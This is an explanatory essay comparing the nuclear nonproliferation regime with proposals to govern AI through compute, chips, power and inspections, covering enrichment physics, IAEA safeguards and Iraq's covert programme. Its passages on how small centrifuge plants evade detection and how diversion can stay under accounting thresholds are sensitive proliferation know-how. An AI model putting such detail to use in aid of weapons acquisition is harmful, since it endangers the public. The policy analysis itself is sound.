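# Nuclear nonproliferation's layered controls as a model for governing AI scaling

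## What a bomb needs and what a large AI training run needs

The nuclear nonproliferation regime is the body of treaties, inspections and export rules that governments use to try to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons. A state that wants a bomb needs certain materials, the plants that make them and the machinery that goes into the plants, and the regime works largely by making each of these harder to get. Since about 2023, politicians, company heads and researchers have proposed similar arrangements for artificial intelligence (AI), often treating the specialised chips that train the most capable models as the equivalent of uranium and plutonium. To judge these proposals, one needs to know roughly how a state makes a bomb and how a company trains a large model.

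### From ore to weapon

*Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, divides the process of acquiring a nuclear weapon into three stages: producing the nuclear material, building a weapon around it, and fitting the weapon to a means of delivery.

Two routes lead to the material, and both normally begin with uranium ore. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. On the uranium route, a mill turns the ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, a chemical plant converts the yellowcake into a compound suitable for enrichment (usually uranium hexafluoride), and an enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235. Most enrichment plants now use gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin fast enough to separate the two isotopes by their small difference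 in mass. The most common power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 2 and 5 percent. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent, and bomb makers prefer more than 80 percent. Many commercial enrichment plants could be reconfigured to make enough highly enriched uranium for hundreds of weapons a year.

The plutonium route uses the uranium-238. Inside a reactor, some of it absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, at about one gram a day for each megawatt of heat. A small 30-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time yields about 10 kilograms a year. The plutonium comes out mixed with unconverted uranium and radioactive by-products, so the operators must separate it chemically, a step called reprocessing. Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium are the fissile materials, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb.

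The second stage is easier than its reputation suggests. In a gun-type weapon, a propellant drives pieces of highly enriched uranium together. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a competent designer could trust such a weapon without testing even its chemical explosives. An implosion weapon, which squeezes the fissile core with explosives, does require tests of the explosive system, though a simple version needs no nuclear test. The basic principles have been public for decades. According to a technical appendix on the website of the US broadcaster PBS, simple nuclear weapons are easy to design, make and deliver for anyone with an adequate supply of fissile material. Delivery becomes hard mainly when a state wants a warhead light and rugged enough for a missile. Every state that worried the Office's analysts in 1993 already had combat aircraft, and a civilian vehicle could also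 carry a weapon.

Most of the difficulty of building a bomb lies in producing the fissile material, and most of the Manhattan Project's money went there. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945, in dollars of the time. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, took $1.19 billion, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, took $390 million, together 84 percent of the total. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, cost $74 million, or 4 percent. The project built several kinds of enrichment plant side by side because nobody knew which would work, so later programmes need not have split their budgets in the same way. But half a century later, the Office of Technology Assessment still expected a state to spend many times as much on producing the material as on designing and making the other components. It estimated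 that producing the material domestically would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars. Iraq, which secretly pursued several enrichment methods before 1991, spent more than 20 times the cost of a minimal programme.

Material production is also the stage most visible to outside observers, because the plants are large and specialised. For both reasons the analysts called these plants the principal "chokepoints" for controlling proliferation. From here on, "chokepoint" means an input that is necessary, has no practical substitute, and is hard enough to obtain that whoever controls it controls the outcome. The companion chapter in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) adds that steps that are easy, or that rely on widely available know-how and equipment, are therefore poor candidates for control.

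International nonproliferation relies mainly on three institutions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. Safeguards are a system of declarations, accounting, seals, cameras and inspections used to check that the material stays in peaceful use. The treaty also forbids members with nuclear weapons from helping others acquire them.

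The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civil nuclear technology and carries out safeguards. Its inspectors mainly try to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is roughly the amount that could be enough to make a bomb.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a voluntary group of 48 governments, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. Its members agree on common export rules by consensus, and each government is responsible for applying them in its own law. The NSG keeps a trigger list of items made especially for nuclear use, whose export requires safeguards in the receiving state, and a dual-use list of items with ordinary industrial uses that could also help make a bomb.

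### From chips to model

An AI model of the kind at issue is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, the model weights. During training, computers work through great quantities of data and adjust the weights step by step until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and a simple product gives it:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

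Speed here is the peak number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that goes into useful arithmetic. It stays well below one because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some fail.

The research group Epoch AI tracks large data centres through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. According to its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, updated in October 2026, the data centre that Amazon has built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of 818,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. The site's combined peak speed is 1.62 × 10²¹ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. A training run that used the whole site for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at an assumed utilisation of 40 percent would perform 1.62 × 10²¹ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 5 × 10²⁷, operations. With 16-bit numbers,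 which the site's chips process at about half the speed, the total would be about half as large. These totals describe what the site could do and are not estimates for any actual model. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* cautions that a whole data centre does not necessarily serve a single training run.

The formula also shows how a developer can trade one factor for another. A tenth of the chips would reach the same total in 900 days instead of 90, if utilisation stayed the same. A delay that long would usually defeat the purpose of a frontier training run, which trains a model at or near the most capable yet built. A developer willing to finish later has more scope to use fewer chips.

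Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name data, algorithms and computing power as the three technical inputs to AI, all of which require skilled people. The model learns from the data, and the algorithms determine how much capability a given amount of data and computing yields. A better algorithm can replace a good deal of hardware. For example, the researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had about as much data and computing power as their predecessors. The chips need electricity, buildings and cooling, and somebody has to pay for all of this before the model earns anything. Sastry and colleagues single out hardware as the governable input because it is a physical product from a highly concentrated supply chain, whereas people can copy and share data, algorithms and trained models.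 Some governments already restrict exports of this hardware.

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents. By the middle of 2026 the record had passed 1.1 million, at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In the table below, the figures for Colossus 2 come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, and the rest come from the New Carlisle page.

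| Site and date | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Power for computing hardware | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, mid-2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| New Carlisle, October 2026 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | $39.3 billion |
| Colossus 2, early 2027 (projected) | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |
| New Carlisle, early 2028 (projected) | 1,746,000 | 1,925 MW | $72.9 billion |

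For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. These figures are all estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Counting physical chips would rank the two sites differently from measuring their computing power. Colossus 2 holds at least 440,000 Nvidia processors, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing, and each is equivalent to about two and a half H100s. The first seven buildings at New Carlisle hold nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, equivalent to only 300,000 H100s. At that ratio, the whole New Carlisle site must contain well over a million chips, yet it has less computing power than Colossus 2 and needs about 50% more electricity per unit of computing.

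A cluster needs chips, electricity and money together, so the scarcest of them, the binding constraint, limits its size. At Colossus 2, each H100-equivalent takes about 0.85 kilowatts and $32,000. At those ratios, a company with $40 billion, an order for a million H100-equivalents and a 600-megawatt grid connection could pay for about 1.2 million H100-equivalents but power only about 700,000. More money or chips would not let it run a larger cluster unless it also found more power.

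Unlike a chokepoint, a binding constraint can move. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated growth up to early 2025 and projected that the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. Chip production and investors' commitments seemed likely to keep pace, which left electricity as the tightest of the three constraints. But companies look for ways around a shortage. The owner of Colossus 2, for example, installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi to get the system running quickly. An input that is scarce this year is still a poor chokepoint if a determined buyer can find it elsewhere or wait for it.

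### The nuclear model in debates about AI

The most common proposal is an "IAEA for AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested it with two colleagues in 2023, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made a similar proposal that year. Altman returned to the idea in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally (Independent on Saturday, *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*, 2026). People mean different things by the phrase. The policy researcher Miles Brundage writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that one key ingredient is access, meaning that the agency would see enough of the chip supply chain to know where the biggest data centres are, and could inspect them. Others, such as Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, appeal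 to the precedent more loosely. They point out that the world has governed dangers from nuclear weapons to infectious disease before, and say that it must now do the same for AI.

Some arms control specialists think the comparison is misleading. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that a bomb requires particular materials, which leave measurable traces and which governments can withhold, while AI is general-purpose software that nobody can contain this way. They prefer drug regulation or the UN's climate science panel as precedents. Their objection applies most strongly to controls on finished models. They concede that training can take heavy investment and enormous computing power, and most of the nuclear-style proposals target training.

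Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, surveyed the academic side of the debate in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). She searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, then followed up the reference lists of what she found. She kept publications that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons. She sorted the remaining 43 works into four problem areas.

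One group of analyses covers the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists tried to keep fission research secret and the United States proposed, in the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. A second group, on security and strategy, includes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", under which participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and jointly restrict non-participants' access to essential inputs. The third concerns international institutions and agreements. Hatz found that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" discuss the model's limits as well as its uses. Mauricio Baker is among the more hopeful, arguing that verification could become manageable if inspectors focused on hardware. The last group draws on the domestic regulation of nuclear power, such as the rule that an operator must show in advance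 that its risks stay below a set threshold.

Hatz's central finding is that writers use the analogy for purposes other than copying institutions. They draw on it for a vocabulary of deterrence and stability. They also use it, including the differences between the two technologies, to identify what is likely to fail. Finally, they use the bold plans that governments took seriously in the 1940s to make equally bold ones respectable to discuss now. This is a fair reply to critics who dismiss the comparison merely because AI and nuclear weapons differ, though her selection rules probably favoured authors who already found it worth making.

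The nuclear precedent gives governments a vocabulary for controlling AI, but it does not settle whether any particular control would work, which a government needs to know if it plans to license chip sales or send inspectors into data centres. Work on this has begun. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines whether each of 24 of the agency's tools could help verify an agreement on AI. The regime as a whole needs the same examination, to establish which of its controls would carry over to the chips, electricity and capital behind a frontier training run, and what properties those inputs would need for the controls to work.

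## Why fissile material was the decisive input

A government that wants to control a technology through one of its inputs needs an input with particular properties. In what follows, an input is decisive if it meets five conditions:

1. It is necessary: nobody can get the result without it.
2. It has no substitute.
3. It is hard to make.
4. The amount needed is roughly fixed.
5. Inspectors can detect it and count it.

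The first three conditions describe a chokepoint. The last two determine whether anyone can control it, because an inspector has to know what quantity of the input matters and how much of it a state has. Fissile material meets the five conditions better than any other input to a bomb, although it has become far easier to make since 1945.

### The reasoning of 1946

American officials and scientists worked out the case for controlling materials within a year of Hiroshima. In early 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a board of consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how an international body could control atomic energy. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, starts from the fact that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction.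 The consultants saw no sign that this would change, and wrote that protection against misuse would be vastly more difficult if a state could get atomic energy from clay or iron. They also wanted to control thorium, because a state with some uranium to start the reaction could use thorium to make additional explosive material. High concentrations of both elements occur only under special geological conditions, which limited the area that anyone had to watch.

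*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* divides the making of a bomb into three problems: getting the raw material, producing plutonium and uranium-235 in sufficient quality and quantity, and turning them into a weapon. It calls an activity dangerous if it solves any one of these. Its list of dangerous activities covers uranium mining and refining, enrichment, the reactors that make plutonium, the plants that extract it, and research on atomic explosives. All of these except the weapons research are ways of obtaining or producing material. The report leaves alone activities that involve only small quantities, such as the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and low-powered research reactors, because nobody could make a weapon from them.

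The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspectors could not make nationally owned plants safe. By one estimate it cited, guarding a single enrichment plant of the wartime type against diversion would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. The report predicted that rivalry between nations would defeat even a good inspectorate. It proposed instead that an international agency own and run every activity it classed as dangerous. A state that opened a uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, and nobody would have to judge what it meant to do with the ore.

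The United States took these ideas to the United Nations in the Baruch Plan, which failed. The later regime leaves enrichment plants and reactors in national hands and relies on inspection, which is close to the arrangement the consultants had rejected. Governments kept the consultants' account of where the danger lies but not their remedy. Although fissile material was the decisive input, the consultants also believed that every stage from raw material to weapon needed some control, because no control at a single point would be reliable enough.

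### Substitutes and the two routes

A weapon could also use materials other than uranium-235 and plutonium. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, James Acton notes that the United States has tested warheads containing uranium-233, which a reactor produces from thorium. Neptunium-237 could also work, but nobody separates it on a significant scale. These alternatives do little to weaken the control, since a state would need a reactor and a chemical separation plant to get either one, just as it would for plutonium. The IAEA safeguards uranium-233 and monitors separated neptunium.

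A stronger objection is that there are two chokepoints, because highly enriched uranium and plutonium come from different plants. Controls must indeed cover both, since a regime that watched only enrichment would leave the plutonium route open. But both routes produce fissile material, and a state can't build a bomb without it. If other governments can block both, the state has no third way to a bomb.

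Watching two routes is also manageable because few states have the plants. In about 2016, Acton counted nine states that operated both enrichment and reprocessing plants, five that only enriched and one that only reprocessed. By comparison, about 110 states could make at least some of the non-nuclear components used in nuclear facilities. Holdren (2026), in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, describes reprocessing, which the plutonium route requires, as more demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal than enrichment.

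### Secrecy about design

Governments have kept weapon designs secret since the Manhattan Project. In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, tested how much protection this secrecy gives. The test became known as the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would be next to get the bomb.

In the spring of 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that has published the surviving documents, the physicists had to avoid all classified information and could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, so that facial expressions could not give them a hint. They completed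 their design after about three person-years of work and put it through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Dobson later recalled a Livermore weapons designer telling them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

The result has limits. Nobody built the device, and the recruits, whom Livermore chose strictly, could use the laboratory's computers. The same weapons designer, James Frank, doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well, since these were in the top quartile of American PhDs. A real programme would also need practical skills with explosives and electronics, which people learn mainly by doing the work. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a small terrorist group could do. It does show that even almost 60 years ago, secrecy alone could not long keep a state with a few good physicists from a workable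 design.

The experimenters also estimated the cost of their imaginary programme, and plutonium was the main expense. A reactor and its processing plants would cost about $60 million to build, in the prices of the time, and another $10 million a year to run. They would need several hundred staff, whereas the design had taken two or three people.

### How much material matters

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets the significant quantity at 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. At 60 percent enrichment, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is contained in about 42 kilograms of uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, which a state would have to enrich further, the significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. These values allow for material lost in processing, and the agency warns against confusing them with critical masses.

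Many specialists think the values are too high. According to Acton, critics argue that even a relatively unsophisticated state could design a first weapon that uses less material. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, though it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the critics are right, a state could take enough material for a bomb without crossing the threshold inspectors plan around.

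The obvious remedy is to lower the values, but that would be expensive. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money. Setting the values has therefore become a political question as well as a technical one, and the IAEA still uses the uranium figures it published in 1980.

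Controls can work despite a factor-of-two dispute over how much material a weapon requires. A skilled designer can use less than a beginner, but both need kilograms, so a threshold written in 1980 still means roughly what it did then.

Fissile material is also unusually easy to count. As Acton explains, the mass of each isotope stays the same except inside a reactor, so the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must equal the uranium-235 in the product and the waste. This is the basis of material accounting, in which inspectors compare what a plant should hold with what they find. Measurements are never exact, so the comparison gives statistical confidence rather than certainty.

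### Separative work

The effort of concentrating uranium-235 does not grow in step with the percentage. Physicists measure this effort in separative work units. The number of units depends on how much uranium goes in and comes out and at what concentrations, whatever machine does the sorting. If a plant turns a mass of feed *F* into a mass of product *P* and a mass of waste *W*, then

separative work = *P*·*V*(*x*ₚ) + *W*·*V*(*x*ᵥᵥ) − *F*·*V*(*x*ᶠ)

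where each *x* is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream and *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]. The function *V* is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture approaches purity in either one, so the sum measures how much sorting the plant has done.

Holdren works through an example in which the waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Producing a kilogram of uranium at 5 percent, the level for a modern power reactor, takes 7.29 separative work units. A kilogram at 93 percent, which weapon designers are said to prefer, takes about 202 units if the plant starts from natural uranium. Starting from reactor fuel instead takes only 58 more units, because the 19.7 kilograms of fuel required already took 19.7 × 7.29, or about 144 units, to produce. Making the reactor fuel is therefore 71 percent of the total work.

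In the table below, the shares for uranium enriched to 5 and 60 percent come from Holdren, and the share for 20 percent comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021). Iran Watch's *Iran Moves Closer to a Bomb* gives the same share, 90 percent, for uranium enriched to 19.75 percent. The middle column starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, and assumes an ideal plant that loses none of the 7.

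| Share of uranium-235 | Atoms left from the original 1,000 | Share of the effort already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 1,000 | 0% |
| 5% (power reactors) | 140 | 71% |
| 20% (some research reactors) | 35 | about 90% |
| 60% (Iran's most enriched stock in 2025) | 12 | 97% |
| 93% (weapons) | 8 | 100% |

Starting with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, an enrichment plant removes 860 unwanted atoms to reach 5 percent and only about 130 more to reach roughly 90 percent. The mass of material shrinks as the percentage rises, so later steps take much less effort (World Nuclear Association, *Uranium Enrichment*). Goldston (2026) calculated in *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* that Iran's 60 percent stock had taken about 55,330 separative work units to produce and needed only 564 more to reach 90 percent, so 99 percent of the work was already done. Other assumptions give slightly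 different shares. A single group of 175 of Iran's more advanced centrifuges could do the remaining work in about seven months.

A control that began at weapons grade would therefore start when almost all the enrichment work was done. It has to begin at the enrichment plant, even if the plant makes only reactor fuel, and cover stocks of that fuel. The IAEA's rules follow this logic. The main safeguards procedures exempt mining and ore processing but apply once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Controlling enrichment is difficult because the civilian demand is genuine. By Holdren's figures, a plant just large enough to supply one big power reactor could instead do the enrichment for more than a dozen weapons a year.

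The boundary at 20 percent has a physical basis too. Below it, a bomb would need an impractical amount of uranium. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants similarly suggested "denaturing" fissile material so that it could fuel a reactor but not a bomb. They warned that the line between safe and dangerous would not stay fixed, and specialists now disagree about the 20 percent line. Several companies plan reactors that run on uranium enriched to just under 20 percent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) reports that in June 2024 five scientists, including Scott Kemp and the weapons physicist Richard Garwin, argued in the journal *Science* that such fuel could be used directly in a weapon. The American Nuclear Society published a rebuttal, and the five replied, according to the NNSA (2025), the US agency responsible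 for nuclear security. In January 2025 the agency was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025).

### From diffusion plants to centrifuges

A bomb takes roughly as many separative work units today as it did in 1945, but each unit costs far less. The largest wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge used gaseous diffusion. Compressors pushed uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers, and the slightly lighter molecules containing uranium-235 passed through a little more readily. Each stage raised the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.4 percent, so weapons-grade uranium required well over a thousand stages, each with its own compressors. The plant employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres under a single roof,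 and by 1945 used almost three times as much electricity as Detroit (Kemp 2014, *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*).

A stage of centrifuges raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 20 to 50 percent, and even early models needed only 30 or 40 stages to reach weapons grade. According to the World Nuclear Association, gaseous diffusion uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, while modern centrifuges use about 50. Holdren puts the centrifuge figure at 100 to 150, which still means diffusion uses at least 16 times as much electricity. Centrifuges have since replaced diffusion entirely in commercial enrichment.

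They also made small plants practical. Kemp estimates that a plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps as little as $20 million. Acton estimates that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale would cost much more, at least a few hundred million dollars, even with stolen designs. His figure is for development, and a state that has to develop the technology pays for years of failed machines as well as for the plant. Most governments could afford either sum.

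A centrifuge plant is hard to find. It gives off about 160 watts of heat per square metre of floor, comparable to a restaurant, and can occupy an ordinary industrial building. A diffusion plant gives off about 10,000 watts per square metre, which shows up clearly in infrared images. Most of a centrifuge plant's pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so little uranium leaks out that could be detected from a distance. Because each centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, operators can also switch from making reactor fuel to making highly enriched uranium within days, far faster than in a diffusion plant.

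The consultants of 1946 foresaw this possibility. They described the Oak Ridge plants as huge and power-hungry and thought they would probably always be so, but added that this was "not a law of nature". The change weakened the control by making fissile material easier to make and its production easier to hide. A bomb still needs about the same amount of material, though, and inspectors can still count it wherever they have access. Much of the work of control has therefore shifted to searching for undeclared facilities and controlling centrifuge parts.

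Lasers could make enrichment plants smaller still. Acton recounts that an American laser programme ran for 27 years and cost more than $2 billion before its owner abandoned it in 1999. A different laser process later looked more promising, and in 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed GE Hitachi to build a commercial plant using it. The company had advertised that the plant would be smaller and use less energy than a centrifuge plant. The regulator considered the effect on proliferation to be another body's responsibility, but no other part of the government took it up. The company wrote its own assessment, which was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. The laser process is still under development.

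### Lifting one control at a time

To compare the barriers, we can imagine that a state with competent engineers but no nuclear weapons decides to build one, and that a single control is removed while the rest stay in place.

Removing the control on uranium ore would change little. Uranium is about as common as tin, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview*, and mining is already the most lightly supervised stage. A state could buy as much ore as it liked, but to make fissile material it would still have to build either an enrichment plant or a reactor and a reprocessing plant.

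Publishing a complete weapon design would save a state a few person-years of work by a handful of physicists, judging by the Nth Country Experiment. The physicists could do that work while others built the plants to produce fissile material. The design would be most useful to someone who already had the material.

Unlimited money would help more, because the state could try several enrichment methods at once, as the United States did during the Second World War, and hire people who had enriched uranium before. But it still could not buy fissile material if nobody would sell it, and building plants to produce the material would take time. Iraq spent lavishly and still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War cut its efforts short.

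If the state could buy highly enriched uranium on the open market, it would no longer need a mine, an enrichment plant, a reactor or a reprocessing plant, and it would avoid most of the programme's cost. No other change would shorten the programme nearly as much. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn highly enriched uranium metal into finished weapon components in 7 to 10 days if it had already built the necessary workshops and prepared the rest of the bomb. Holdren cites estimates that Iran would need between a month and a year to make weapons once it had the material.

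Free trade in complete centrifuge plants would help a state seeking nuclear weapons more than free trade in anything else except fissile material itself. The state would have to install and run the machines, which would take longer than buying enriched uranium and give other governments more chance to notice, but it would end up with the same material and the means to make more. This is why controls on equipment are important. They would matter much less if the state could buy fissile material directly, and they matter more as enrichment plants become smaller and easier to hide.

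## How inspectors count nuclear material and search for hidden plants

A centrifuge plant fits into an ordinary building, so inspectors who visit only known plants can miss a hidden one. IAEA inspectors therefore look for material and facilities that a state never declared, as well as checking that its declared nuclear material is still there and still in peaceful use. They check declared material through accountancy backed by physical measurement. To find undeclared facilities they depend on scattered clues, and the agency barely attempted this before 1991.

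### From declaration to inspection

An NPT member without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all the nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities. The state first submits a report listing this material, then reports what comes in, goes out and changes form.

The state also gives the agency the design of each facility. Inspectors compare the drawings with the building, preferably during construction, since a pipe is easier to see before workers pour concrete around it. They look for routes by which material could leave unnoticed. The agency then divides the plant into material balance areas, zones small enough for the operator to measure everything that crosses the boundary. Inspectors return over the life of the plant to check that nobody has altered it.

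About once a year the operator takes stock of everything in the plant, and inspectors check the list. They cannot measure every item, so they choose a random sample and use methods of different precision. A handheld radiation detector quickly exposes an empty or dummy container. Weighing and longer radiation measurements can reveal that someone has removed part of the contents. Only laboratory analysis can detect a small shortfall spread over hundreds of containers. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a network of 26 laboratories supports this work.

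Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, though it can't stop them from doing so. If the seal is intact and the camera has recorded nothing suspicious, inspectors can assume that the contents are what they measured last time. They call this continuity of knowledge, and if they lose it, they have to measure again.

Much of the equipment now works unattended. Some facilities use laser curtains that register any intrusion into a storage area, and many instruments send their data directly to the agency's offices. At seven facilities in Canada, deep-learning software helps inspectors review camera footage. The IAEA reports that its cameras, electronic seals and monitoring systems were available more than 99.9 percent of the time in the year to June 2025. In Ukraine, this equipment maintained continuity of knowledge at facilities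 that the war made hard for inspectors to reach. This required the cooperation of the Ukrainian authorities, since a government that wants to stop the monitoring can remove the cameras.

### The material balance

For each material balance area, and for each period between two stocktakings, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The result should be exactly zero in a store of intact fuel assemblies, because inspectors can count them one by one. It is almost never zero in a plant that handles material as liquid, powder or gas, because some material sticks to the pipes, some leaves in the waste, and every measurement is slightly wrong.

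Consider a reprocessing plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to do. About 667 kilograms pass through each month. Suppose that the plant closes its balance monthly and that the uncertainty of the result (one standard deviation) is 1 percent of the month's throughput, which is the accuracy the IAEA expects of plutonium accounting at such plants. The uncertainty is then 6.7 kilograms, not far below the significant quantity of 8 kilograms. One month's accounts might look like this:

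500 kg + 667 kg − 650 kg − 512 kg = 5 kg unaccounted for

Nobody can tell from this figure whether any plutonium is missing. Even if none were, measurement error alone would produce a gap of 5 kilograms or more, in either direction, almost half the time.

Inspectors could set a threshold and investigate only larger gaps. If they accept one false alarm in every 20 months without theft, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold is about 11 kilograms. But if someone took a full significant quantity in one month, the measured shortfall would exceed 11 kilograms only about one time in three. To catch the theft 95 percent of the time without more false alarms, the plant would have to reduce its uncertainty to 2.4 kilograms, less than 0.4 percent of throughput.

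Closing the balance only once a year would raise the uncertainty to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Monthly balances do not fully solve the problem, because a thief could take 700 grams a month and have enough for a bomb within a year without any single month looking unusual.

Accounting is weakest at the plants that handle the most material. At a plant a tenth as large, the same 1 percent would be less than 700 grams a month, and a missing significant quantity would stand out. In 2003 Japanese officials disclosed that the Tokai reprocessing plant had produced about 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected over some 25 years. They later attributed most of the gap to plutonium left in waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of what the spent fuel had contained. The IAEA found no sign of diversion, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out. At large plants the agency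 adds cameras, continuous monitoring and frequent inspection, and at Rokkasho it helps run an on-site laboratory.

### Timeliness goals

Inspectors need to detect a diversion before the state can finish a bomb, so the IAEA sets timeliness goals, which are the longest times that should pass between a diversion and its discovery. The goal is one month for a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a July letter. The same goal applies to separated plutonium. For plutonium still in spent fuel, the goal is three months, because the state would first have to reprocess the fuel. For low-enriched or natural uranium, it is a year.

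These intervals roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into weapon components. But a well-prepared state would need less than two weeks to convert highly enriched uranium metal, so inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still be too late to prevent the conversion. The goal gives other governments a reasonable chance of a warning, and a state considering diversion has to take that chance into account.

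### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1972. It bought a research reactor, usually known as Osirak, from France and built it at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981, before it started up. Iraq's leaders then turned to enriching uranium in secret.

Iraq put most of its effort into electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and later abandoned as inefficient. Machines called calutrons fire a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a slightly tighter curve, so a collector can catch them separately. The process uses a lot of electricity and labour, but much of the design was public, and Iraqi industry could make many of the parts. Foreign governments were not looking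 for it because they did not expect anyone to choose such an old method. Iraq built a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and began a second at Ash Sharqat.

Another team worked on gaseous diffusion for several years, struggled to make suitable barriers, and switched to centrifuges in the late 1980s. German engineers with experience of European centrifuges sold it designs, parts and advice, and by 1990 the team had prototypes running. Iraqi scientists also tried chemical and laser enrichment in the laboratory. A weapons group set up a site at Al Atheer, south of Baghdad, to develop the explosives and the rest of the device.

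Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, which inspectors visited about twice a year to check the fuel of Iraq's remaining research reactors. Their routine access covered only the places where Iraq had declared nuclear material, and Iraqi scientists developed their calutrons in other buildings of the same complex. The scientists also made undeclared fuel, irradiated it in a reactor that the IAEA was inspecting, and separated a few grams of plutonium. These activities broke the safeguards agreement, but the inspectors noticed nothing because all the declared fuel was there.

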